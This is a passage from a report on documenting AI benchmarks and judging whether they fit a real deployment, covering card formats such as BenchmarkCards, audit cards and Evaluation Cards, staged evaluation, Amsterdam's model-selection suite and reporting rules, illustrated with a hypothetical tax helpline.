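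All this evidence concerns whether companies run or publish evaluations, so applying it to caveats is an inference, though a small one. If companies give disclosure low priority unless it helps sell the product or satisfies a law, they probably give even lower priority to a sentence that makes a good result look less impressive. None of the published interview findings quotes a company employee who removed such a sentence.

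### Obstacles with less evidence behind them

Confidentiality is the most obvious possible reason for these omissions. Outside evaluators can access a company's models only if the company agrees, and they may have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Staufer and colleagues warn that restrictive agreements could keep important findings out of a report. But their published interview findings include no example of an evaluator who had to leave out a limitation for this reason.

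There is firmer evidence that secrecy keeps other facts from being disclosed. One developer in the study by Reuel and colleagues wanted to estimate the environmental impact of computing, but some providers would not reveal even the postal code of their data centre. The developer could not have disclosed the figure, however willing it was. Li and colleagues found that companies seldom share the internal tests they rely on, so outsiders can't use those tests to learn how published benchmarks fall short.

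Commercial caution may affect which limits conference papers report. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 56.6% of papers whose authors all worked for large companies mentioned a limit on scope, compared with 63.6% of papers with no authors from such companies. Company researchers may be more guarded, but they also have more computing power and can test more models, which could leave them with fewer limits of this kind to report. The study found no other significant difference between the two groups.

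Evaluators may also leave out limitations because the details are hazardous, an equally plausible explanation with even less evidence. Explaining exactly why a test for help with biological weapons might have missed something could help a malicious reader. Nobody in these studies reported withholding a limitation for this reason, though none of the studies set out to ask about it. The risk also doesn't apply to every limitation, because an evaluator can write that the testers had no laboratory experience without describing any experiments. Staufer and colleagues suggest blacking out sensitive passages, as companies already do in financial documents.

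A milder form of the problem affects ordinary benchmarks. One of the five safety developers said that a test prompt is valid only until someone else sees it, because models will soon learn from anything public. When a developer keeps the questions secret for this reason, readers cannot judge how closely the questions resemble real use. A description of who wrote the questions and what they left out would then be more useful than usual, and it would not reveal the questions themselves.

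Finally, developers cannot foresee every use. The few developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed often didn't know who used their benchmarks. This may stop developers from writing down limits, but that is a guess. If the advisers had never imagined that a tax authority would be interested, they would have a fair excuse for not warning it that its callers will leave out important facts.

Asking the deployer would not always solve this. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes a method for describing a setting before testing a system in it. The method relies on the organisation's own policies, process maps and incident records. The paper cites reviews that found that AI documentation is often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date because of poor incentives, limited resources and the way people work. A deployer may therefore be unable to describe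 its own use of a model well enough for a benchmark developer to comment on it.

But the advisers do know what they intended. They could write that tax professionals composed every question, that each question contains all the facts needed for an answer, and that a model gets no credit for asking for more. They would not have to predict anything about helplines, and the statement would take up about a fifth of a typical limitations section.

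## What formats exist for recording assumptions and limits?

The tax advisers could record what they know about their benchmark if they had a form with the right questions. Researchers have been proposing such forms since 2018 and usually call them cards. A card is a short, structured document that records a fixed set of facts about a model, dataset, benchmark or evaluation.

### What datasheets and model cards leave out

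The first cards described datasets and models. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a questionnaire about where a dataset comes from, what it contains and what its makers intend it for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, record a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

Neither datasheets nor model cards suit benchmarks. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) explains that datasheets cover the data but not the evaluation that people build on it. Model cards contain scores, but have no structured way to record how the developer obtained them or what readers must assume when interpreting them. For example, a datasheet for GSM8K would record that contractors wrote the maths problems and that each takes two to eight steps, and a model card would record that a model scored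 95% on them. Neither has an obvious place for the assumption that pupils will type complete questions.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) adds that model cards predate today's general-purpose models. The original guidance has no instruction to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, so a reader may see a score for "reasoning" without learning what produced it. FactSheets, another format from 2019, cover deployment more directly. In them, the supplier of an AI service declares, among other things, how the service fits into customers' work and how the supplier monitors it, but a benchmark developer has no service to describe.

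### Formats made for evaluations

Several teams have since designed cards for evaluations, some with easily confused names. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) proposed a kind of catalogue entry with 30 fields for each benchmark. Raman and colleagues used the same name for a much shorter two-column card about a benchmark's assumptions.

EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, summarise the results of a single model. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, are web pages that software assembles from published results and descriptions. Confusingly, Bordes and colleagues print "Evaluation card" at the top of their factsheets.

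| Format | What it documents | Who fills it in | Intended use | Deployment context | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards (Sokol and colleagues) | A benchmark | Its developers, or software that drafts it | Yes | Partly: fields of application, out-of-scope uses | No |
| BenchmarkCards (Raman and colleagues) | A benchmark's assumptions | Its developers, then each deployer | Yes | Yes | No |
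| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | An evaluation and how it was run | The evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | A model's results | The model developer | No | No | No |
| Eval Factsheets (Bordes and colleagues) | An evaluation method | Its developers | Yes | Partly: under known limitations | Partly: release date, fixed or changing data |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Published results, with their benchmarks and models | Software | Yes | Partly: inappropriate uses | Partly: whether still maintained |
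| Checklist from the review of 445 benchmarks (Bean and colleagues) | A benchmark's design | Its developers | Partly: relevance to real applications | No | No |

A field for intended use helps only if the entry is specific. In the sample card that Sokol and colleagues give for BBQ, the social bias benchmark, the entry for out-of-scope uses is "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is sensible advice about models, but it doesn't identify any wrong conclusion that people might draw from a BBQ score.

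The sample factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is more useful because it includes a warning that a software company could act on. Bordes and colleagues write that HumanEval is unsuitable for judging the quality of production code because it doesn't test style, documentation or security. The maintainers in METR's study rejected working code for similar reasons.

Deployment context gets less attention. The checklist from the review of 445 benchmarks has 27 items under eight headings, and Bean and colleagues demonstrate it on GSM8K. They recommend holding back some questions, analysing the errors models make, and building the calculator into the scoring so that every model has the same help. These changes would make GSM8K a better test of mathematical reasoning, but a school choosing a homework assistant would still not learn whether its pupils ask similar questions.

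Of these formats, only audit cards include an obsolescence criterion, a condition stated in advance under which people should stop relying on a result. Staufer and colleagues give three examples: substantial further training of the model, a change in the system's components, and a new deployment context. If the advisers' results included such a criterion, a tax authority that added a search tool to its assistant would know to test it again. Evaluators also record on the card whether and when they plan to repeat the evaluation. Evaluation Cards have a field for whether a benchmark is current, out of use or replaced, but entries are voluntary.

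In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany new models, and they give examples of reporting they would consider exemplary. A company can use the criteria as a checklist while writing, and an outsider can use them to judge a finished report. STREAM is not in the table because it covers a single area of risk.

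### A two-column card, filled in

Raman and colleagues filled in their card for the benchmark in the British medical trial, where models read full case descriptions and answered alone. The benchmark's developers are meant to fill in the first column of answers once, and each deployer then fills in the second for its own setting. In this example, the setting is patients using a model as a medical assistant.

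| Question | Developer's answer | Does it hold in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | To measure how well models identify conditions and the right level of care | The use is patients consulting a model |
| Who wrote the examples? | Seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience | No: patients write their own queries |
| Are the examples complete? | Yes | Partly: patients may omit or misreport things |
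| One turn or several? | One | No: several |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No: the patient decides |
| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | How often the model picks the correct answer | No: the real outcome depends on what patients do |

The questions about authors, completeness and turns concern task assumptions, while those about the final decision and the outcome concern outcome assumptions. A deployer can therefore tell from its "no" answers whether conversation data will be enough or it must also find out what patients do afterwards.

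The developers can fill in their column without predicting anything. They know that their examples are complete, just as they know how many there are. Suppose a clinic wants to use the same model to help its doctors, who would type in a full case and read one reply. The developers' answers stay the same, but the clinic can now mark the authors, completeness and number of turns as matching its use. It would still answer "no" to the question about the final decision, because the doctor makes that decision. The card therefore works even when the developers don't know who uses their benchmark.

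Raman and colleagues also made a card for medical licensing exams. The developers' answers on completeness, number of turns and who decides are the same as in the first card. These answers would show a hospital what both benchmarks lack, but wouldn't help it choose between them. Raman and colleagues hope that gaps recurring across many cards will show researchers which new benchmarks to build.

They filled in both columns themselves, for tests that other people had built, and this led to an error in one answer. According to the card, three of the seven physicians created the questions and four reviewed them. In the trial, those four actually drew up the list of acceptable conditions independently. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the answer key, and the trial's own researchers would presumably have described it correctly.

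The six questions are based on a few medical studies and miss some things that matter elsewhere. A card filled in for the advisers' benchmark would alert the tax authority to the professional wording, the complete questions and the caller who makes the final decision. It would not cover the search tool that might fetch guidance for the wrong year, or the tax rates that have changed since the advisers wrote their answers. It also would not show that advisers and officials may disagree about whether a reply describing a loophole is good. Each of these would need its own question, such as when someone last checked the answer key.

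*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) partly fills this gap with a template for documenting the conventions that a benchmark's content and scoring take for granted, including date formats, currency, units of measurement and the variety of language. Someone who sees "03/04" from a British caller could then notice that the benchmark assumes American dates.

The second column also doesn't show how large an effect each failed assumption has. The medical card has "no" for both the patients' wording and the number of turns, although Raman and colleagues estimated elsewhere that the number of turns had the larger effect. A deployer with time to investigate only one of them could not tell from the card which to choose.

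### Cards that software fills in

All these forms depend on people filling them in. Reuel and colleagues observe that such documentation is not widely used, and that new forms make evaluators repeat work they have already done for model cards. Their Evaluation Cards therefore start from information already public.

The results come from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format for recording evaluation runs. It comes with programs that convert other formats into it and a shared collection of results. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which fills in the template by Sokol and colleagues. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as their release dates.

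The software first splits each record into single results, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric. It then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". To do this, it removes differences in capitals and punctuation, looks the name up in a table of known variants, and sends any name it can't match to a person for review. Finally, it attaches the benchmark's description to each result.

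Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software had handled 98.3% of the model names correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmark names. A wrong match could put one benchmark's caveats beside another benchmark's score.

Listing results side by side lets readers see disagreements they would miss if they read only one source. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

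To find out what readers need, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people (ten, according to the paper's abstract) from government, industry, research and civil society between February and April 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to rerun a test, and all the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a score. People in both groups had trouble comparing scores from different sources because the test settings often differed. The policy interviewees also stressed that officials need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details.

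The website opens in a summary view that briefly states what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. If the prompt settings are missing, the reader sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings by name. The summary is easy to read, but a bank and a hospital see the same main caveat, even if a different one matters more to each.

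Software can only collect what someone has published. Reuel and colleagues drew on 52 papers to list what evaluators should report, and the list includes several decisions that rarely appear in print, such as what the evaluators committed to before the test, what they learned from a pilot run and what they changed halfway through. They left these decisions off the cards because evaluators would have had to enter them by hand, which would bring back the problem that automation was meant to solve. A card can therefore look complete while lacking decisions that shaped the result.

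The same limit applies to assumptions that developers never wrote down. If the advisers' paper doesn't mention that callers may leave out facts, a program that extracts text from the paper won't find it. A language model that read the benchmark's questions might detect that they are all unusually complete, but Evaluation Cards don't include that step.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration can record some of the missing decisions. Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before a study, so that readers can later compare what they did with what they intended. Reuel and colleagues want their cards to link to such plans and mention PREP-Eval, a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. They leave linking to it as future work, once such a system is in place.

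*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, shows what a plan can contain. The researchers registered their rules for including papers, how they would handle missing values, and how two people would check the coding. They also list where they departed from the plan. They state that the plan was time-stamped before the preprint was released. This is a weaker guarantee than a time stamp from before data collection, because researchers could in principle write such a plan after seeing the results.

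A benchmark developer could use preregistration to handle disagreement between raters. For example, the developers of a safety test could announce beforehand that they will drop any case on which fewer than four of five raters agree. They then can't relax this rule for cases they like, and readers know to ask how many cases were dropped. A deployer could similarly write down the lowest acceptable score before seeing which models reach it.

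But people can register only the decisions they know they are making, so the advisers' plan would probably not have mentioned complete questions either. Building a benchmark also involves trial and error, such as replacing questions that turn out to be ambiguous, so a plan written on the first day might need many amendments.

Raman and colleagues suggest a wider register, modelled on clinical trial registers. It would include trials of language models and smaller studies that test particular assumptions. A health service could look up whether patients tend to follow a chatbot's advice, and might not need to pay for its own study.

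### The case against cards

How much work a card takes depends on the format. A developer could answer six factual questions in a few minutes, while an audit card for a large evaluation might take days. Raman and colleagues answer objections about the amount of work by arguing that a few samples from deployment are enough to test task assumptions, and that most of the work comes at the start. Their argument is weaker for outcome assumptions, which may require a trial to test.

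Automatic drafting saves some writing, but people still have to check the drafts. Sokol and colleagues had a language model draft 100 cards and asked the benchmarks' authors to review them. In 10 of the 25 responses, the authors reported that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Common corrections concerned the dataset's size, the description of the method and the scope of the limitations section. An error in the limitations section is worse for readers than a blank, because it looks like the developer's own view.

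Cards can also be filled in as a formality. The template by Sokol and colleagues has a field for compliance with regulations, which the BBQ card fills with "Ensured for publicly released data" without naming any regulation. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a well-completed card as proof of a good evaluation. They give no grades or pass marks for this reason, but accept that they can't fully prevent it.

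Narrow questions such as "One turn or several?" help because they are hard to answer vaguely. As another safeguard, Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix and explaining every skipped item. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, because developers sometimes have to make practical trade-offs. The explanations let users judge whether the benchmark still suits their needs.

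Another complaint is that there are too many formats. Three more appeared between August and October 2026. *Position* (2026) introduces Fairness Cards, for developers who claim that a generative model has become fairer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) recommends an "evaluation pipeline card" for every scored task in a benchmark that includes the exact prompts and instructions for formatting answers. The third is the template in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* Each deals with a real omission, but a developer who adopted them all would have to enter the same basic facts several times.

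Reuel and colleagues compare their cards with 15 other formats and tools, and concede that adding another standard doesn't by itself solve a coordination problem. Most designers propose linking formats to solve it. The pipeline card complements Evaluation Cards, Dhar and colleagues want EvalCards to link to a benchmark's own card, and Bordes and colleagues want many model cards to share one factsheet. This would reduce duplication if everyone agreed on which formats to link. But a single dominant format has drawbacks too, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could crowd out alternatives and entrench one view of what a complete evaluation is. That view comes from a literature that consists mostly of work in English and on the leading models.

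Verification is a harder problem. Anyone can check whether a public benchmark's tasks have one turn or several, but outsiders can't easily check how evaluators were paid or whether a secret test set is as varied as its developers claim. Even the label on an Evaluation Card that marks a result as first-party or third-party relies on what the reporting organisation states about itself. Staufer and colleagues reply that fraud exists in every field, and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasionally legal action. A written statement at least gives investigators something to check, but it deters fraud only if someone checks it.

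Sokol and colleagues warn that people could use a detailed list of a benchmark's weaknesses to game it. They propose alerting the benchmark's owner whenever someone edits its card, and reviewing the changes. This would guard against tampering, but it wouldn't stop anyone from reading the card and exploiting the weaknesses it lists.

Raman and colleagues argue that people from very different backgrounds now use the same models for different tasks, so they can't all be expected to make the same assumptions. They are responding to the possible objection that cards only state what practitioners already know. The interviews by Mothilal and colleagues support their argument, since practitioners were often confused about their own assumptions.

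### Adoption and effects

Model cards became common, so developers will evidently use a format under some conditions. There is little sign yet that benchmark developers are filling in the newer cards themselves. The template by Sokol and colleagues has probably spread furthest, but software generated the cards in the Evaluation Cards database. Reuel and colleagues have a working website and report that they are integrating it with Hugging Face, where many developers share models and datasets.

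The evidence of STREAM's use comes from outside reviewers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three spring 2025 reports on leading models. Those reports came out before the standard, so the review shows that reviewers can use STREAM but not whether companies follow it.

Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require a card with every benchmark submission. Judging by the compulsory limitations sections at language technology conferences, this would produce cards almost immediately, though many might be brief and cautious. Factual questions might work better under such a rule than an open request for limitations, because a short answer to a factual question can still be complete.

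The evidence that cards help readers is mostly opinion. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten benchmark users, eight of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The participants described how they usually choose a benchmark and then looked at a sample card. A strong majority thought such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. They often praised the sections on methodology, validation and risks, and almost all of them wanted to see an example question and answer, which the template lacked. The study didn't compare choices made with and without a card, so it can't show whether a card would have changed which benchmark they chose.

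The interviewees who tried Evaluation Cards were also positive, and one called the time saved "huge". Reuel and colleagues recruited these interviewees through their own contacts and warn that they may have missed critical views. Raman and colleagues call their card "proposed but not validated". Dhar and colleagues also consider the usefulness of EvalCards unproven. They want to compare short and long versions by testing whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims.

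A fairly cheap experiment could test whether cards improve decisions. Researchers could describe a public helpline to 200 people who choose AI systems at work, and ask them to choose between two benchmarks, one of which clearly fits the helpline better. A random half would also see a card for each benchmark. If 50% chose the better benchmark without the cards and 70% with them, a study of this size would probably detect the difference. If the cards made no difference, adding more fields to them would be unlikely to help.

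## Who should check whether a benchmark fits a particular deployment?

Usually, a benchmark's developers know the test, a deployer knows the use, and neither knows both. The tax advisers remember which questions they threw out and why, but they have never listened to the helpline. The tax authority can replay thousands of calls, but it may not realise that the advisers' scoring rule favours models that guess. The two-column card that Raman and colleagues designed puts both kinds of knowledge on one page, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough and what to do if the benchmark does not fit.

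### How people choose a model now

At present, checking whether a benchmark fits a deployment mostly falls to whoever is choosing the model. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

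People in all three fields used public benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score counted for more than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In research, a better score also counted as success in itself, and one interviewee said a paper won't get published unless its method beats the benchmark. Product and policy staff were harder to convince. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

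They were cautious because they needed to know whether a model was good enough, and a comparison only shows which model is better. One engineer imagined several models scoring 70 to 80% on a legal benchmark. A law firm could not tell from these scores whether to use the models now or wait for one that scored 95%. If human lawyers scored 60% on the same questions, the models would already be doing very well.

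Several interviewees built their own tests when the public ones did not resemble their users' behaviour. A scientist who tested safety features could not use a public safety benchmark because his company defined safety by its own policy. A doctoral student working on medical models found that multiple-choice questions poorly predicted performance in the clinic. Another company relied on manual checks instead of building a benchmark, because the improvements it wanted were too subtle to measure automatically.

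Speech recognition developers were an exception and trusted public benchmarks, because the usual metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what users care about. People seem to abandon public benchmarks because they fit poorly, rather than on principle. Hardy and colleagues recruited people through contacts and referrals, and few of them had rejected benchmarks outright, so the sample can't show how common each habit is.

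Later interviews with another 19 practitioners, all working on language-model products, had similar results. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found that some teams consulted leaderboards to narrow their search, but none ran a full benchmark suite on its product. Seventeen practitioners collected user feedback, fifteen worked with experts in the field, and twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system and noted their impressions.

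Watching people use a system can correct its developers' idea of a good answer. A researcher who worked on voice controls for cars described test sessions in which the engineers saw a bug but users were delighted that the system had done what they wanted. But deployers who test informally may have the right users and still lack a method for using what they learn. Many teams could not turn their findings into improvements because they couldn't tell whether a fault came from the instructions, the search tool or the model.

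### Staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues offer a method in which the deployer does most of the work. Suppose the tax authority has found a model that scores 90% on the advisers' 1,000 questions. The authority first reads the benchmark's card and marks every assumption that fails on the helpline, such as that questions are complete or that conversations last a single turn. It then collects a sample of real calls for the failed assumptions that conversation data can test.

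Next, the authority measures how much each difference affects the score. Its staff mark the model's replies to questions in callers' own words, then its replies in whole conversations, and compare both scores with the 90%. If the score falls sharply, the authority tries to improve the model, perhaps by training it on more examples of the kind it gets wrong, and measures again. It moves on once the remaining drop is below a threshold that practitioners set for themselves.

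The remaining assumptions concern what callers do with the replies. The authority ranks these by importance and looks for earlier research that settles them. If nobody has studied whether callers follow a chatbot's tax advice, and the answer could change the result a lot, the authority runs a behavioural study or a randomised trial. If an assumption fails, the authority can still continue the project. It could, for instance, measure success by counting errors in tax returns instead of correct replies.

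This order usually saves money, because calls are cheaper to collect than trial results. But if callers ignore the assistant however good it is, the authority will have wasted money and months improving replies that nobody uses, and it would have done better to start with a small study of callers.

The claim that a few samples are enough to test task assumptions is also somewhat optimistic. Marking about 150 calls would probably be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but detecting a fall to 85% would take more than 500, and someone who knows tax law has to mark every one.

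Since all deployers start from a public benchmark, they have at least one score in common. Their later results apply only to their own settings, and outsiders can examine those results only if the deployer publishes them.

Raman and colleagues have not taken a system through these stages from beginning to end. Their analysis of the British medical trial broke a known gap into parts. It does not show whether a health service could have used the stages to find the gap in advance, and the last stage might have required a study much like the trial itself.

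### Starting from people's concerns

A deployer that starts from a benchmark may overlook problems unrelated to the benchmark's questions. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, by Matthew Holmes, Thiago Lacerda and Reva Schwartz, therefore starts with the deployment setting. Its example is an imaginary, publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them.

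A team first collects the operator's existing documents, such as its hiring policies, the software contract and a list of the people involved. It then interviews staff and managers and maps how hiring works in practice. A language model can summarise the documents, but the team usually has to talk to people to learn about time pressure and unofficial workarounds.

The team then turns people's concerns into constructs. Suppose a manager asks whether recruiters are relying on the tool too much and losing their skills. The team names this "over-reliance" and writes down how it could happen. Busy recruiters might accept the top-ranked candidates by default, and the chatbot's summary might influence how they read an application. The team can then decide what to observe, including how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary before the application.

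All this goes into a "Context Brief", which also lists the decisions that the evaluation should inform and the facts that nobody knows yet. The brief separates questions that the operator can answer with a computer test from those that require watching people at work. For example, the operator could check the accuracy of the chatbot's summaries on a computer, but would have to observe recruiters to find out whether they rely on the summaries too much.

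The brief contains no final metrics, so an evaluator still has to design the tests. Schwartz and colleagues had earlier suggested following context specification with red-teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how often they occur in ordinary use. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework that covers the whole process, begins with context specification and ends with continuous monitoring.

The main drawback is that the team needs people who understand the technology, people who understand measurement and people who can run a good interview, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack them. Comparing organisations is also difficult if each defines its own constructs, although a research programme at Virginia State University plans to support shared libraries of constructs. However, job applicants and recruiters can read a brief and object to it, which they could hardly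 do with a scoring program.

The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. The City of Amsterdam has done something similar without following their procedure. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city built a set of tests for choosing language models. In interviews with 18 staff, even technical people struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own projects.

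The city set up an advisory board of nine of its own experts, including a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values in a questionnaire, and the whole board then discussed what each value meant. Members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, provided it was honest about its limits, so the team listed honesty separately from factual accuracy. There was no honesty benchmark in Dutch, so the team made one with 530 prompts, some of which rested on a false premise or left out necessary information.

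Of more than 30 models, GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy (0.76) and lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. If the city had chosen by factual accuracy alone, it would have picked the model least likely to admit that it couldn't answer. The team had turned the models' reasoning off or down as far as possible, so GPT-5 might behave differently in normal use.

Other parts of the suite fit the city's work less well. The scores for factual accuracy came from machine translations of general English benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. The board also wanted to know how models would perform when they searched the city's own documents, but the first version of the suite does not test this. The team used sentences from the city's own communications to test how well models rewrite official language in plain Dutch, but nearly every model got 4 out of 5, so this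 result was little help in choosing between them.

Amsterdam's experience also shows how much a deployer's priorities depend on whom it asks. The board gave inclusion its highest rating. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who were surveyed cared far more than the board about quality and factual accuracy, and much less about inclusion and sustainability. The team used the survey mainly to check that it had not missed anything important, and Samson and colleagues recommend giving users more weight next time. They also advise using the suite only to draw up a shortlist, then running tests on the particular task. Their results are test scores, which can't show whether the city's staff or residents are better off.

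### Revising the test from use

A test that fits a deployment at first can stop fitting later. Li and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep revising a safety test while people use the system. They call this "bricolage", a French word for making do with whatever is at hand.

They take the term from Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. These data scientists could seldom collect the data they wanted. Someone trying to predict which patients have the greatest "healthcare need", for example, might predict the cost of their care instead, because the hospital already has the bills. But costs understate the needs of patients who could not get care. If a model could not predict one measure, the data scientists might swap it for another. Validity was only one of their five criteria, alongside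 simplicity, predictability, portability and use of resources.

The version for safety tests has more structure. Developers begin with a theory, such as a written account of what makes tax advice misleading, and build a first test from it. Once the assistant is in use, they learn from call records which questions the test lacks, perhaps ones about a new tax. Red-teamers look for failures that callers haven't yet encountered. Complaints reveal replies that would have passed the test but misled someone. The developers then add or remove questions, or retire the test if it no longer serves its purpose.

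Developers rarely update published benchmarks regularly. Only one of the five developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed did so, and the others had no plans to. The researchers want to keep public benchmarks and have academic benchmarks and companies' internal tests complement each other.

Judging by the interviews, some companies already adapt their internal tests in roughly this way, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Li and colleagues did not try the method. The teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had mixed success with similar habits. One interviewee, who worked on an educational product, had turned his gut reactions into a reusable list of "quality markers". Another, at a large software company, said her team's evaluations had not been systematic and so had not influenced the design.

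### The case for starting with theory

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that developers should settle what they are measuring before they decide how to measure it. They use the example of a model that writes demeaning things about social groups. They call everything people might mean by "demeaning" the background concept. Developers narrow this to an explicit definition by choosing particular groups and listing patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. They then develop instruments from the definition, including instructions for labeling the text and a rule for adding up the labelers' counts. Finally, they apply the instruments to a sample of the model's output to get the measurements.

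Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people without technical training take part in the check. Without reading any code, a disabled person could point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". When developers skip the definition, someone else has to supply it. Crowdworkers for CrowS-Pairs, a social bias benchmark, had only a broad description of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

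Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, also argue for more systematic work, because tests made case by case rarely scale. They compare AI to cars. The car industry first blamed drivers for accidents. Regulators then began to consider how well a car protects people in a crash, and Europe later extended this to pedestrians and cyclists. The measure improved because people kept revising a shared definition of safety.

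Li and colleagues call such top-down approaches inflexible to feedback from use and cite both papers as examples, which is not quite fair to either. Wallach and colleagues accept that developers often have to revise their definition, and insist on checking validity again in each new context. Weidinger and colleagues ask for feedback from deployment. If users misapply code that works, for instance, Weidinger and colleagues would add a test of whether the code is easy to understand. Since bricolage can also begin with theory, the two sides differ mainly in how freely they would let a test change.

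Frequent changes to a test make its results harder to compare. Suppose the helpline's assistant scores 90% in January and 84% in June, after the authority switched to a newer model and added calls about a new tax to the test. The newer model may be worse, or the test may be harder. Running January's model on June's test would help to settle this. If the old model gets 83%, the test has become harder and the new model is probably no worse. The old model may no longer be available by then, so the authority should also keep a set of questions that it never changes.

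Clear definitions also help organisations compare results. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) recommend that evaluators define the context and the metric as explicitly as the concept. Two helplines with different questions could then at least see whether they had measured "misleading advice" in the same sense.

A theory-based approach takes a lot of work at the start. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a broad concept into a measurable one as cognitively demanding and introduces AI tools to help with it. Bricolage can begin with little effort, but the work continues for as long as the system is in use because someone has to read the records and mark new answers.

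Running a large shared benchmark is also expensive. According to Weidinger and colleagues, one run of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Many organisations can share the results of such a run, but a tax authority would have to pay alone for a test tailored to its helpline.

Bricolage is also harder for outsiders to scrutinise. A test made from helpline calls contains people's private tax affairs, so the authority could not simply publish it. Companies also keep test data private to stop models from training on it, as an engineer told Hardy and colleagues. The authority could still publish its definition of misleading advice and a record of each change to the test, while keeping the questions private. Critics could then dispute the definition even though they couldn't check the marking.

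Neither side has shown that its approach leads to better deployment decisions. Wallach and colleagues draw on their industry experience, but they don't compare tests built from explicit definitions with tests built in other ways. The best reason to start with a definition is that once a team has written down what it means by "misleading", it can tell whether a later revision improved the test or changed what it measures.

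### Dividing the work

The deployer has to make the final check, because only it can observe its own users and find out what they did next. But it is not necessarily impartial. A tax authority that has already announced its new assistant, for example, has a strong reason to decide that the remaining gap between benchmark and deployment is small enough. Someone outside the project should make that decision, or at least approve the threshold for an acceptable gap before the results come in.

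The benchmark's developers have less to do, but only they can describe how they chose the questions and scored the answers, and they need to revise that description when they change the test. In return, deployers could tell them where the benchmark didn't suit their use. Li and colleagues suggest that bodies such as NIST collect this feedback, since developers who never hear from users have little reason to keep a benchmark up to date.

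Small organisations will need help with their share of the checking. A tax charity with three employees cannot convene an advisory board or run a trial, but it could use a larger deployer's evaluation. Amsterdam, for example, has published its comparison of models, which other Dutch public bodies can use. This works best for needs that organisations share, such as honest answers in Dutch. The charity would still have to try the model on its own clients' questions, but it could begin with a few dozen.

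How much checking is needed depends on the possible harm. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". If the tax authority wants a tool that helps its lawyers find passages in the tax code, a week's trial may be enough, because the lawyers can read each passage themselves. On the public helpline, a caller may not discover a mistake until the penalty arrives, so the authority should compare the tax returns of callers who used the assistant with those of similar callers who spoke to staff.

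## What do governments and standards bodies ask evaluators to state?

The tax advisers could publish their benchmark without mentioning that every question is complete, and the tax authority could adopt a model without recording why the score should apply to its callers. A law could require them to write down both, and a voluntary standard could at least describe what a good record contains.

Staufer and colleagues looked for such rules in 21 texts that they considered influential, including laws, international declarations, voluntary frameworks and the safety policies of six AI companies. They gave a text a point for each kind of information it requires or recommends evaluators to report, and no point if it only mentions the subject. Counting the points for three kinds of information gives these totals:

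| | Regulations (6) | Other norms (9) | Company policies (6) | All (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Limitations | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
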